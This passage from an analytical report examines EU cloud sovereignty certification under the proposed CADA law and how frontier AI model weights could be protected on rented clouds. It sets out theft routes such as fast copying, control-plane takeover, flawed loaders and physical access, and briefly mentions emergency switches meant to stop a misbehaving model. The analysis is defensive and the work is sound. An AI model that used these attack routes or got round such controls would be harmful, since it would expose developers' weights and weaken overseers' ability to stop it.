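The criteria also don't require customers to hold their own encryption keys or providers to offer confidential computing. Keys must be in the EU, but the provider may hold them. Administrators of one level 3 cloud might therefore be able to read any customer's memory, while another level 3 cloud might encrypt that memory and release keys only after attestation. Some of these protections may come from the separate security certificate, but CADA doesn't specify them.

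CADA's levels, like SecNumCloud, describe protection from foreign governments and companies but not from the provider. Even at level 4, the provider's employees may be able to read customers' data if they are EU citizens.

### What the auditors look at

The provider assesses itself for level 1. For the higher levels, it needs a positive opinion from a private auditor. The European Commission lists the evidence that auditors should request, most of which is documents, as the table shows.

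| Claim | Documents | Records from the system | Tests or inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and data are in the EU | Leases, invoices, network diagrams, contracts | Access logs, monitoring and deployment records | None listed |
| Staff meet the rules | Passports, payroll, organisation charts | Records of who used which system | None listed |
| No foreign company has control | Share registers, shareholder agreements, board minutes, loans | Record of foreign requests and the replies | None listed |
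| Support comes only from the EU | Contracts, register of subcontractors | Network restrictions, privileged-access controls | None listed |
| Nobody can tamper with the software remotely | List of components, change procedures | None listed | The provider's test reports; access to the source code |

Documents are the right evidence for some of these claims, because an auditor can't discover a shareholder's veto by testing a server. The list on ownership is thorough. It covers every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, through each layer of companies up to the ultimate owners, as well as creditors the provider depends on.

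Documents and logs are much weaker evidence of what someone could do than of what they did. The Commission says the provider should show that unauthorised third parties are "in no circumstances technically or operationally able" to obtain customer data without permission, and it suggests access logs, policies and data-flow diagrams as examples of proof. A log can show that no engineer in Seattle connected last year, but somebody would have to test an engineer's credentials from Seattle to find out whether one could connect.

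The most extensive evidence required is for software. The provider has to supply test plans and reports, and give an independent auditor the right to examine source code. It also has to identify and test alternative software, and have a plan for switching to it. But the provider does its own tests for remote tampering, and the list doesn't include a check that the running program matches the source code, so the requirements don't rule out the method the SolarWinds hackers used.

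The separate security certificate was supposed to supply more of the technical testing. But CADA levels 2 and 3 require a certificate only at the "substantial" level, and the Cybersecurity Act reserves penetration tests for "high". EUCS, the scheme for these certificates, doesn't exist yet. Until it does, a country's own scheme applies if it has one, so a French service could rely on SecNumCloud, which includes penetration testing. In a country without a scheme, the provider has to show that it follows the highest available standards. The same CADA level could therefore rest on different amounts of testing.

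This weakness can be fixed. The Commission can amend the list of evidence without a new law, and must review it at least every 18 months. The list is also only indicative, so auditors may ask for anything else they need, and could arrange an attack on the service from outside the EU. But the provider chooses and pays the auditor, and few companies would pick one known for asking for much more than other auditors do.

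### Who approves the result

The Commission's bill tries to limit the influence a provider gains over its auditor by paying it. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and in the previous 12 months the auditor can't have sold the provider other services related to the matters audited. Anyone who has audited the provider under these rules in the past ten years can't carry out a new audit. However, an auditor must review the audit opinion every year, and the original auditor is allowed to do this.

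After a positive opinion, the authority of the country where the provider has its main establishment examines the evidence within 60 days and drafts a decision. Authorities in other EU countries then have 60 days to object. If none objects, the service's assurance level applies throughout the EU. If the authorities can't agree, they may refer the dispute to the Commission, which decides.

A provider could take advantage of this by basing its main establishment in a country with a lenient or overworked authority. Other countries can object, but only if their staff have time to read several hundred pages about a service based elsewhere. The Parliament's two rapporteurs, the members who lead its work on the bill, have warned of "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing". Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that they want common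 EU standards and accredited auditors. Accreditation would at least let someone other than the provider decide which auditors are competent.

After recognition, the provider must report any change that could affect its level, and authorities can inspect its premises and impose fines. Customers can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the rules. That could be worth more to them than the capped liability in a standard cloud contract, but they would first have to discover the breach and prove their loss.

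### How much use each level would get

The Commission expects about 70% of public-sector use to need only level 1, 20% level 2, 9% level 3 and 1% level 4. *Cloud* describes the first three figures as shares of government data, while Mondaq describes the last as a share of public services. Either way, about 90% of the public market would remain open to foreign-controlled providers.

Each member state would have to assess which public activities matter for public order and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for them. The Commission could overrule a choice it considers inadequate. Other public bodies would need at least level 1. An authority could depart from these rules if no suitable service exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Because so few services are near level 4, these exceptions could become common.

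Critics who want more independence find this too generous. *Cloud* cites the German news site netzpolitik.org, which reported that the bill leaves room for American companies. The European Pirate Party warned that CADA's support for new data centres could strengthen those companies further, because the bill doesn't restrict who may build the centres. The criticism is fair as industrial policy. For secrecy, who owns the market matters less than whether the risk assessments put a ministry with a real secret at level 1.

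### The dispute over cost

An industry-funded estimate puts the cost at €115 billion, more than six times the Commission's upper figure of €18 billion. Either could be roughly right under its own assumptions, because the cost depends heavily on how many organisations have to leave their present provider. It is modest if only 10% of public-sector use moves to levels 3 and 4, but much larger if hospitals, banks and power companies have to move too.

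techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* offers another figure that is easier to test. techUK, which represents British technology companies, estimates that CADA would cost the British economy between £19.55 billion and £22.34 billion over five years. It says that it counted only the loss of public contracts at levels 3 and 4, plus 10% for effects on private customers.

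That comes to about £4 billion a year. If levels 3 and 4 make up a tenth of public-sector use, as the Commission expects, British companies could lose that much only if the EU's public bodies spent close to £40 billion a year on cloud services and British companies held every contract at those two levels. Three American companies have about 70% of the market. techUK must therefore be assuming much wider use of levels 3 and 4, or counting effects well beyond the lost contracts. Its figure looks too high as an estimate for the Commission's version of the law.

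### The rapporteurs' draft

Rapporteurs Diego Solier, a Spanish conservative, and Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch Green, presented their draft changes on 11 November 2026. Van Lanschot argued that Europe's critical systems run on technology that someone else can switch off. Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento* reports that he asked whether a hospital or a grid operator could lose service tomorrow, as a court has today.

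According to techUK, the draft would make these changes:

- A common list would assign activities to levels. Critical health information, social security and tax records would need level 3. Defence, intelligence and classified information would need level 4.
- Private companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking would have to assess which of their activities need level 2, 3 or 4.
- Organisations would have six months to leave a service that doesn't meet their level, instead of up to 12.
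- EU residents, and not only citizens, could do the work covered by the rules.
- Providers would have more freedom to move metadata and telemetry out of the EU.
- The Commission could not use its power to amend the levels to weaken them.

The common list would probably push far more than 9% of use into level 3, because health, social security and tax records are a large part of what governments store. Together with the extension to private companies, this would bring the cost closer to the industry's estimate than the Commission's original bill would. techUK has good reason to call the six-month deadline unrealistic, because few services could currently meet level 3.

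Looser rules on metadata would save providers money but would weaken secrecy, since metadata is often easier to obtain than the content itself.

The rapporteurs also want the Commission to recognise foreign countries through "delegated acts" rather than "implementing acts". The Parliament can veto a delegated act but not an implementing one, so techUK's claim that this change would make foreign access easier is doubtful. A decision to recognise the United States would have to survive a vote by members who see American control as the problem.

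The draft is only the rapporteurs' opening position. The Parliament's committees were due to debate it on 1 December, and the member states' draft removes defence and national security from the law. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the sovereignty levels will be one of the main points of dispute when Parliament and the member states negotiate. Final adoption is planned for late 2027, so no provider can yet have a CADA level, even if its advertising suggests otherwise.

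### Questions to ask of any certificate

1. **Which threat do the criteria address?** If a certificate covers resistance to hackers, it may tell the customer nothing about court orders. A rule on ownership, in turn, says little about hackers.
2. **Does it protect the customer from the provider itself?** Most certificates assume that the provider is honest. If the customer doesn't want to, it needs evidence on keys, attestation and administrators' access.
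3. **Whose data does it cover, and in which services?** In CADA's list of evidence, "customer" means a public body. A private company that rents machines in the same building should get written confirmation that the same controls apply to it. The law's definition of a cloud service also leaves out AI models themselves, even when a cloud hosts them.
4. **What did the examiner do?** The customer should ask for the list of tests, who ran them and whether anyone tried to reach the data from outside. A report based on interviews and policies can show that a design is sensible, but not that the machines follow it.
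5. **Which components did the examiner leave out?** Processors, accelerators, firmware and the build system are the likeliest gaps, because examining them is expensive and often needs the manufacturer's help.
6. **Who chose the examiner, and who can overrule it?** A provider that disagrees with one private auditor can hire another. It can't do that with a national agency such as ANSSI, although an agency may also want its country's cloud industry to succeed.
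7. **What has changed since the examination?** The customer should find out which updates and other changes trigger a new examination, and whether the provider is the one who decides.
8. **What can the customer do if the certificate lapses?** SecNumCloud lets customers leave without penalty. Elsewhere they may have to negotiate that right, and they should do so before they move their data.

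## Applying the tests to frontier weights

European sovereign clouds protect records such as patient files, tax returns and ministry correspondence. The same tests apply to a frontier model's weights but give different results, because weights are a different kind of secret and AI developers have closer ties to their cloud providers than hospitals do.

### How weights differ from records

Weights are small for their value. Developers often run models at about one byte per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes.

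A thief usually needs lasting access to steal a hospital's records, because new ones arrive every day, but needs to succeed only once to steal a model. Nobody can then recall the copy, so audits, fines and damages protect an AI developer less than they protect a hospital. A fine for one leaked patient file may make a provider guard the other files better, but once a model has leaked, the provider has nothing left to guard until the developer trains the next one.

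Weights are easier to protect than hospital records in one respect, because half of a model's weights won't run, while half of a hospital's records are worth roughly half as much as the full set. A limit on outbound traffic can therefore give a developer time to stop a theft before the thief has anything useful. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes such limits among its stricter measures. They work against an intruder but do little against a provider, which runs the network equipment and can carry a disk out of the building.

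A hospital can also leave old records encrypted for years, but a developer earns money from weights only while a server is using them in plaintext. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical at the scale of frontier models.

Running a model also creates more copies of its weights, and a thief needs only one. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them. In practice it would need 16, because servers usually hold eight. A cluster of 4,000 H100s could therefore run 250 complete copies.

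The biggest mismatch is legal, because a US court order isn't foreign to an American developer. Moving the weights to a French operator would expose them to French orders without removing their exposure to American ones. A French developer that rents American machines, however, is in much the same position as a French hospital that does the same.

### Providers that invest, resell and compete

European rules treat a cloud provider mainly as a vendor that a foreign government might pressure. But a provider that has little use for a hospital's records may have its own use for an AI developer's weights.

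Like Amazon, Google both sells Claude and competes with it, through its Gemini models. Microsoft also sells Claude. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Habryka noted that all three offer Claude from many places. He inferred that the weights are in a large number of ordinary data centres, without the precautions that providers take in high-security government clouds.

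In May 2026 Anthropic also rented all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Its owner, SpaceX, develops the rival Grok models. Sensemaker's *Anthropic's compute week*, a blog post about the deal, highlights a "reclaim clause", so Anthropic may also depend on a competitor's willingness to let it keep using the machines.

Amazon's roles give it conflicting incentives. As an investor, it would lose money if Claude leaked to a rival. As a reseller, it needs working copies of the model and engineers who keep them running. As a competitor, it could learn a lot from the weights. European certificates don't test for this conflict, because their ownership rules cover only which country controls the provider and leave out whether it competes with its customer.

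### Five places to run the same model

Suppose an American developer wants to offer a trillion-parameter model to European customers. It trusts its own staff but wants to keep out the company that runs the machines. It has five options:

1. An ordinary cloud region, with the root key outside the provider's systems.
2. A separate cloud that the provider owns, like the AWS European Sovereign Cloud.
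3. A cloud that a local company runs on licensed software, like S3NS.
4. Confidential servers and GPUs in an ordinary region, with the developer's own key service elsewhere.
5. Its own hardware, in a building it controls.

The table lists verdicts on how well each option protects the running model. Verdicts marked with an asterisk are inferences from the design. The others rest on statements by a regulator, provider or hardware maker.

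| Threat | Ordinary region, external keys | Provider's separate cloud | Locally run licensed cloud | Confidential computing | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | Weak | Partial | Strong if served on the supplier; weak if served on the operator | Probably strong* | The developer receives the order* |
| Insider at the provider or operator | Depends on the server design* | Fairly strong | Strong against the supplier's staff; weak against the operator's | Strong against remote access | Strong; only the developer's own staff remain* |
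| Intruder in the control plane | Weak* | Strong if the intruder is in another region; weak if inside* | The same, but depends on a smaller operator* | Strong if the keys are elsewhere | Depends on the developer's skill* |
| Malicious update | Weak* | Weak* | Partial* | Partial* | Partial* |
| Physical access | Weak* | Weak* | Weak against the operator* | Weak | Strong if the developer guards the building* |
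| Interruption | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Fairly strong* |

**Legal order.** With external keys alone, the running model falls under the EDPB's use case 6, for which the regulators found no effective protection. AWS would contest an improper order for data in its separate cloud, but would comply if it lost. In a licensed cloud, the local operator can reach the weights, but the American supplier can't. With confidential computing, the provider could hand over only encrypted memory, unless a court could make it attack its own processors. A developer with its own hardware would also have to obey a valid order, but nobody else could comply without its knowledge.

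**Insider.** The first option protects against insiders only as well as the provider's servers do. AWS's Nitro design limits what staff can do in either kind of AWS region, and the separate cloud also shuts out staff outside the EU. S3NS shuts out Google's employees, but not its own administrators.

Confidential computing does better. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to running proprietary models on someone else's machines, says that people with privileged access to the host, network or data centre shouldn't see the weights "through normal platform control". This protection covers an administrator at a keyboard, but not a technician who attaches a device to the memory.

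**Intruder in the control plane.** With external keys, an intruder who controls the provider's key service can send the developer's key manager a request that looks legitimate. A separate cloud keeps out an intruder who has broken into the provider's other regions, but not one who breaks into that cloud directly. The same is true of a licensed cloud, where a smaller company has to detect the attack.

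Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls every machine outside the protected environment. The attacker could start new virtual machines, but these would fail attestation and so couldn't get the decryption key. This protection works only if the attacker can't control the key service. In their example, an attacker takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights and edits the key policy to allow decryption. A developer with its own hardware avoids the shared control plane but has to build and defend its own.

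**Malicious update.** In the first two options the provider installs its own code beneath the developer's software, and no outside company screens it. S3NS's quarantine probably catches crude attacks. Confidential computing makes a hostile hypervisor much less dangerous, but the developer still relies on the chip makers' firmware and often on the provider's start-up code. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, ran a chat service on a confidential H100. Its paper *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) notes that security against the cloud provider requires either virtual-machine code that outsiders can inspect or the developer's own virtualisation software. The group assumed this condition was met in its experiment, but a developer with valuable weights would have to make sure it was met. A developer running its own machines can delay and test updates, but the chip makers still write the firmware.

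**Physical access.** The provider controls the building in three of the five options, and the local operator controls it in a fourth. Nvidia lists physical attacks and side channels among the threats that confidential computing doesn't stop. Using the developer's own hardware is better only if the developer also chooses the guards, watches who enters and knows which contractors have opened the servers.

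**Interruption.** Three of the options work only while an American provider is willing to continue the service and its government allows it. An external key manager adds another point of failure. S3NS could keep running after a break with Google, but only for a while. Nvidia says the operator of a confidential server can still switch it off, block its network or refuse to start it. A developer with its own machines doesn't need a cloud company's consent, though it still needs electricity and replacement chips.

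For this developer, the fourth option is the best way to keep its weights secret on rented machines. It protects against the most likely thieves, such as a dishonest administrator or an intruder using the provider's tools. Only the fifth option protects against a provider that decides to open the servers.

A licensed cloud would be a poor choice by itself because the developer would have to trust a new operator and would gain little legal protection. The developer could combine the third and fourth options if the local cloud offered confidential GPUs as well as confidential virtual machines.

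### OpenAI's models on Delos

Germany has the clearest example of an American frontier developer moving onto a sovereign cloud. OpenAI and SAP announced "OpenAI for Germany" in September 2025, with a launch planned for 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would supply the models, Microsoft would supply the cloud technology, and SAP's subsidiary Delos would provide the cloud for German public bodies. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs for AI work.

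The companies promised data sovereignty, security and legal compliance, but they did not say in the announcement who could access OpenAI's weights, where the model would be decrypted or who would hold the keys. The omission is understandable, since a German ministry mainly wants to know who can read its prompts.

If Delos runs the machines without confidential computing, the trust boundary around the weights would change roughly as follows.

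| Party | OpenAI's model on Microsoft's ordinary cloud | OpenAI's model on Delos |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's engineers | Inside | Inside |
| Microsoft's administrators | Inside | Outside, if the separation works |
| Delos's administrators | Outside | **Inside** |
| Microsoft as author of the software | Inside | Inside, through updates |
| Chip makers | Inside | Inside |

Delos's administrators would replace Microsoft's, and OpenAI would have to trust at least as many companies as before. Germany benefits because its courts and regulators have more power over a German operator. Whether OpenAI benefits depends on how well Delos chooses its staff and protects their accounts.

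The ministry wants to keep OpenAI and Delos from reading its prompts, and OpenAI wants to keep its model from being copied by the ministry or Delos. Confidential computing could do both in one protected environment, provided that the ministry and OpenAI can each check the program inside it.

### Gemini and S3NS

S3NS offers fewer AI services than Google's ordinary cloud. *S3NS & Sovereignty*, an analyst's report (Patience, 2026), says that in March 2026 customers could rent H100 GPUs and run their own models on them. S3NS planned to add parts of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI applications, in the second half of the year. The platform would offer only open models at first, and Gemini would follow at an unspecified time.

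Open models cause no difficulty, because anyone can already download their weights. Gemini is harder because S3NS exists to keep Google away from customers' data. To offer Gemini there, Google would have to put the model's weights, one of its most valuable secrets, on machines that its own staff can't access.

On Google's ordinary cloud, Google is both the developer and the operator, so the weights stay within one company. On S3NS, the boundary around them would also include S3NS's administrators, and the separation that keeps Google out of customers' files would also prevent it from monitoring its own model. Google would have to trust S3NS or use hardware that S3NS's administrators can't read.

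This may be one reason Gemini has no date, though the delay could equally come from engineering work, qualification or low demand. S3NS also planned to have confidential virtual machines qualified in the first half of 2026, but Google would need confidential GPUs as well.

### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer could use a cloud provider for inference (running a trained model to answer users) without sharing the weights with the provider. The main component is a small program, called the loader, which runs in hardware-protected memory, fetches the encrypted model and decrypts it there. The loader is easier to examine because the same one works for many models and needn't change often.

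The developer and provider then have to agree on who builds the loader, because the provider could add code that leaks the weights and the developer could add code that leaks customers' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest letting every party audit the source code and check the binary with a reproducible build. If a reproducible build isn't possible, specialists can compare the binary with the source.

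Nvidia is less demanding. It says parties don't usually need unrestricted access to each other's source code. They can agree on signed software, approved measurements and conditions for releasing the key, and reserve source review for the most sensitive uses. That is sensible for most businesses, but the stricter rule is better for frontier weights because a signed program can still leak them.

The paper considers three places for the key service:

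| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own key service | Easy to set up; built-in support for attestation | The provider, or someone who breaks into the developer's account, could use the key |
| A machine the developer controls elsewhere | The provider can't change the rules for releasing the key | The developer has to secure the machine and check attestation correctly |
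| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves it | Hard to build, especially where the environment has no permanent storage |

The paper acknowledges that the first location breaks the design's main guarantee. For particularly dangerous models, the developer can also connect the key service only when a server needs to load the model.

If researchers find a flaw in an approved loader, an attacker can also run that old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw to reach the weights. The developer has to revoke the old version's access to the key as soon as it learns of the flaw.

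For accelerators with no confidential mode, the paper describes connecting the accelerator directly to a protected processor and blocking other programs from using the connection. It calls this approach "not airtight", partly because data travel between the two chips unencrypted.

The design also has two gaps that matter a lot for the largest models. It doesn't cover the links between accelerators, although a trillion-parameter model may need 16 GPUs that constantly exchange data. And it doesn't cover training, when the weights are created.

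RAND defines five security levels for model weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that these levels require confidential computing with protection against physical attack, and keys that the protected environment generates and stores. Nvidia says its technology doesn't protect against physical attack. A developer on rented machines would therefore also need locks, guards and tamper detection, which the provider would supply.

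Smaller versions of the idea are already on sale. The *Security Model* of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, describes a service that runs models in protected hardware so that nobody, including Cohere, can read customers' prompts during inference. An Intel service checks the attestation, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. The product is good evidence that confidential inference is commercially practical, but weaker evidence that the design could protect a model that a foreign intelligence service badly wants.

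### OpenAI's proposals for trusted chips

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for six new security measures, including trusted computing for accelerators. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* describes the aim as GPUs that can prove their identity cryptographically and weights that stay encrypted until they are loaded.

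OpenAI has since begun designing its own accelerators with the chip company Broadcom. It plans to deploy the first, an inference chip called Jalapeño, by the end of 2026. It intends to use the accelerators in both its own facilities and partners' data centres.

A developer that designs its own accelerator could build in attestation and control the keys behind it. Amazon both designs Trainium and owns the data centres where it runs, but running the developer's chip in a partner's data centre would separate those roles. The developer would still have to trust Broadcom and the factory that makes the chip.

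TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that OpenAI's hardware chief has also proposed protected execution in processors and accelerators, monitoring, and switches that stop a cluster in an emergency. The switches are meant to control a misbehaving model, but an intruder could also use them to interrupt the service, so the developer would need to decide who can operate them.

### What developers promise about their providers

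*OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security* covers OpenAI's international projects and says of access to the company's models and systems that "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval." It also promises hardware-backed security and continuous oversight of the people who have access. But a hypervisor's administrator may be able to copy memory without anyone's approval, so the value of the approval requirement at a particular site depends on the hardware protections there.

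Anthropic's commitments have led to a more detailed dispute. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In 2025, the policy's ASL-3 standard covered attempts by "corporate espionage teams" to steal weights but excluded sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process weights.

Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the standard therefore had to cover espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He wrote that such a team, with a senior executive's backing, would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that run Claude. He doubted that Anthropic could withstand such an attack and concluded that the company was probably breaking its own policy.

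Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague, counted people at partner companies who had authorised access as insiders, so he said that the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario. Habryka thought that few readers would understand "insider" that way.

Both of Anthropic's answers can be true. Anthropic may apply the same standard everywhere, but that standard doesn't promise to stop a provider's executives. Habryka has the better argument about the wording, since people ordinarily understand a company's insiders to be its own staff and contractors. But Anthropic is more convincing on how likely a provider is to steal the weights. Habryka himself put the chance that any of the three companies would consider the theft worth attempting within a year at about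 6%. That figure is a guess, and the criminal penalties and lost business that could follow suggest the chance is lower.

The policy has changed since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 appears only among the recommendations, for models with more dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that introduced this split, says Anthropic did not lower any existing protections.

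Under one of the recommendations, developers would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights if they were all subject to a credible safety regime. Google is both a developer and one of Anthropic's cloud providers, so Anthropic could then meet the recommendation without locking Google out. That makes sense for preventing catastrophic misuse, but it doesn't protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

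Anthropic is also working on more isolated systems. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, reports that the company has built prototype environments to see how much extreme security would reduce productivity. The company focused on running workloads in them and did not build matching physical controls. It plans to use isolated environments for inference in the near future. A separate prototype checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that someone had altered the model but not that someone had copied it.

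### What exclusion costs

Keeping the provider out can mean giving up most of the available computing capacity. The 4,000 GPUs planned for Delos are less than 2% of the number in Colossus 1. The comparison is rough, because the GPUs may differ and a service for German officials needs far less computing capacity than a frontier developer. But it shows why a developer couldn't simply move to a sovereign cloud. Only the richest developers can own their hardware. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in custom data centres in Texas and New York, which it is building with the company Fluidstack, but it still relies heavily on cloud providers.

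A separate operator is also slower to offer new technology. S3NS used to take about six months to release a service after Google delivered it, according to Patience, and expects to reduce this to about one month. It rents H100s only in groups of eight, which is expensive for small jobs. The delay matters more than the group size to a developer of large models, because waiting a month for a new generation of chips or software could put it behind its competitors.

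Isolation can also slow researchers down. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. Its later plan to isolate inference systems is consistent with this, because a server that answers users needs far fewer connections than a laboratory where researchers constantly change code and move data.

The most serious drawback may be losing the provider's security expertise. Hyperscalers have guarded data centres and responded to attacks for many years. Anthropic added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security only in October 2026, as it expanded its own data centres and its use of rented machines without the provider's hypervisor. It aims to make most of these improvements by July 2027. A developer that left its provider too early might protect its weights from an unlikely theft by Amazon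 but expose them to theft by a foreign state, which is more likely.

A developer can keep using a cloud provider's machines while removing the provider's access to the weights. Under Nvidia's division of responsibilities, the company that runs the servers is still trusted to keep them available, install firmware and respond to incidents, but it doesn't get the model keys or the decrypted weights. The developer keeps the provider's capacity and most of its expertise, but has to pay for a key service, a carefully built loader and staff who understand attestation. Customers may share that cost because the protections also keep their prompts private, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out.

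This is convincing for inference, where the program is small and changes slowly. It is less convincing for training, which involves many more people and programs. In both cases, the provider still has physical access. A developer could reserve its own buildings for training and unreleased models, and serve customers from confidential servers in the cloud.

A model developer could also keep some models off machines it doesn't trust enough. OpenAI says it will assess the risks of each new deployment in its international projects, because some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain environments. The most sovereign clouds could then offer European public bodies only older or less capable models.
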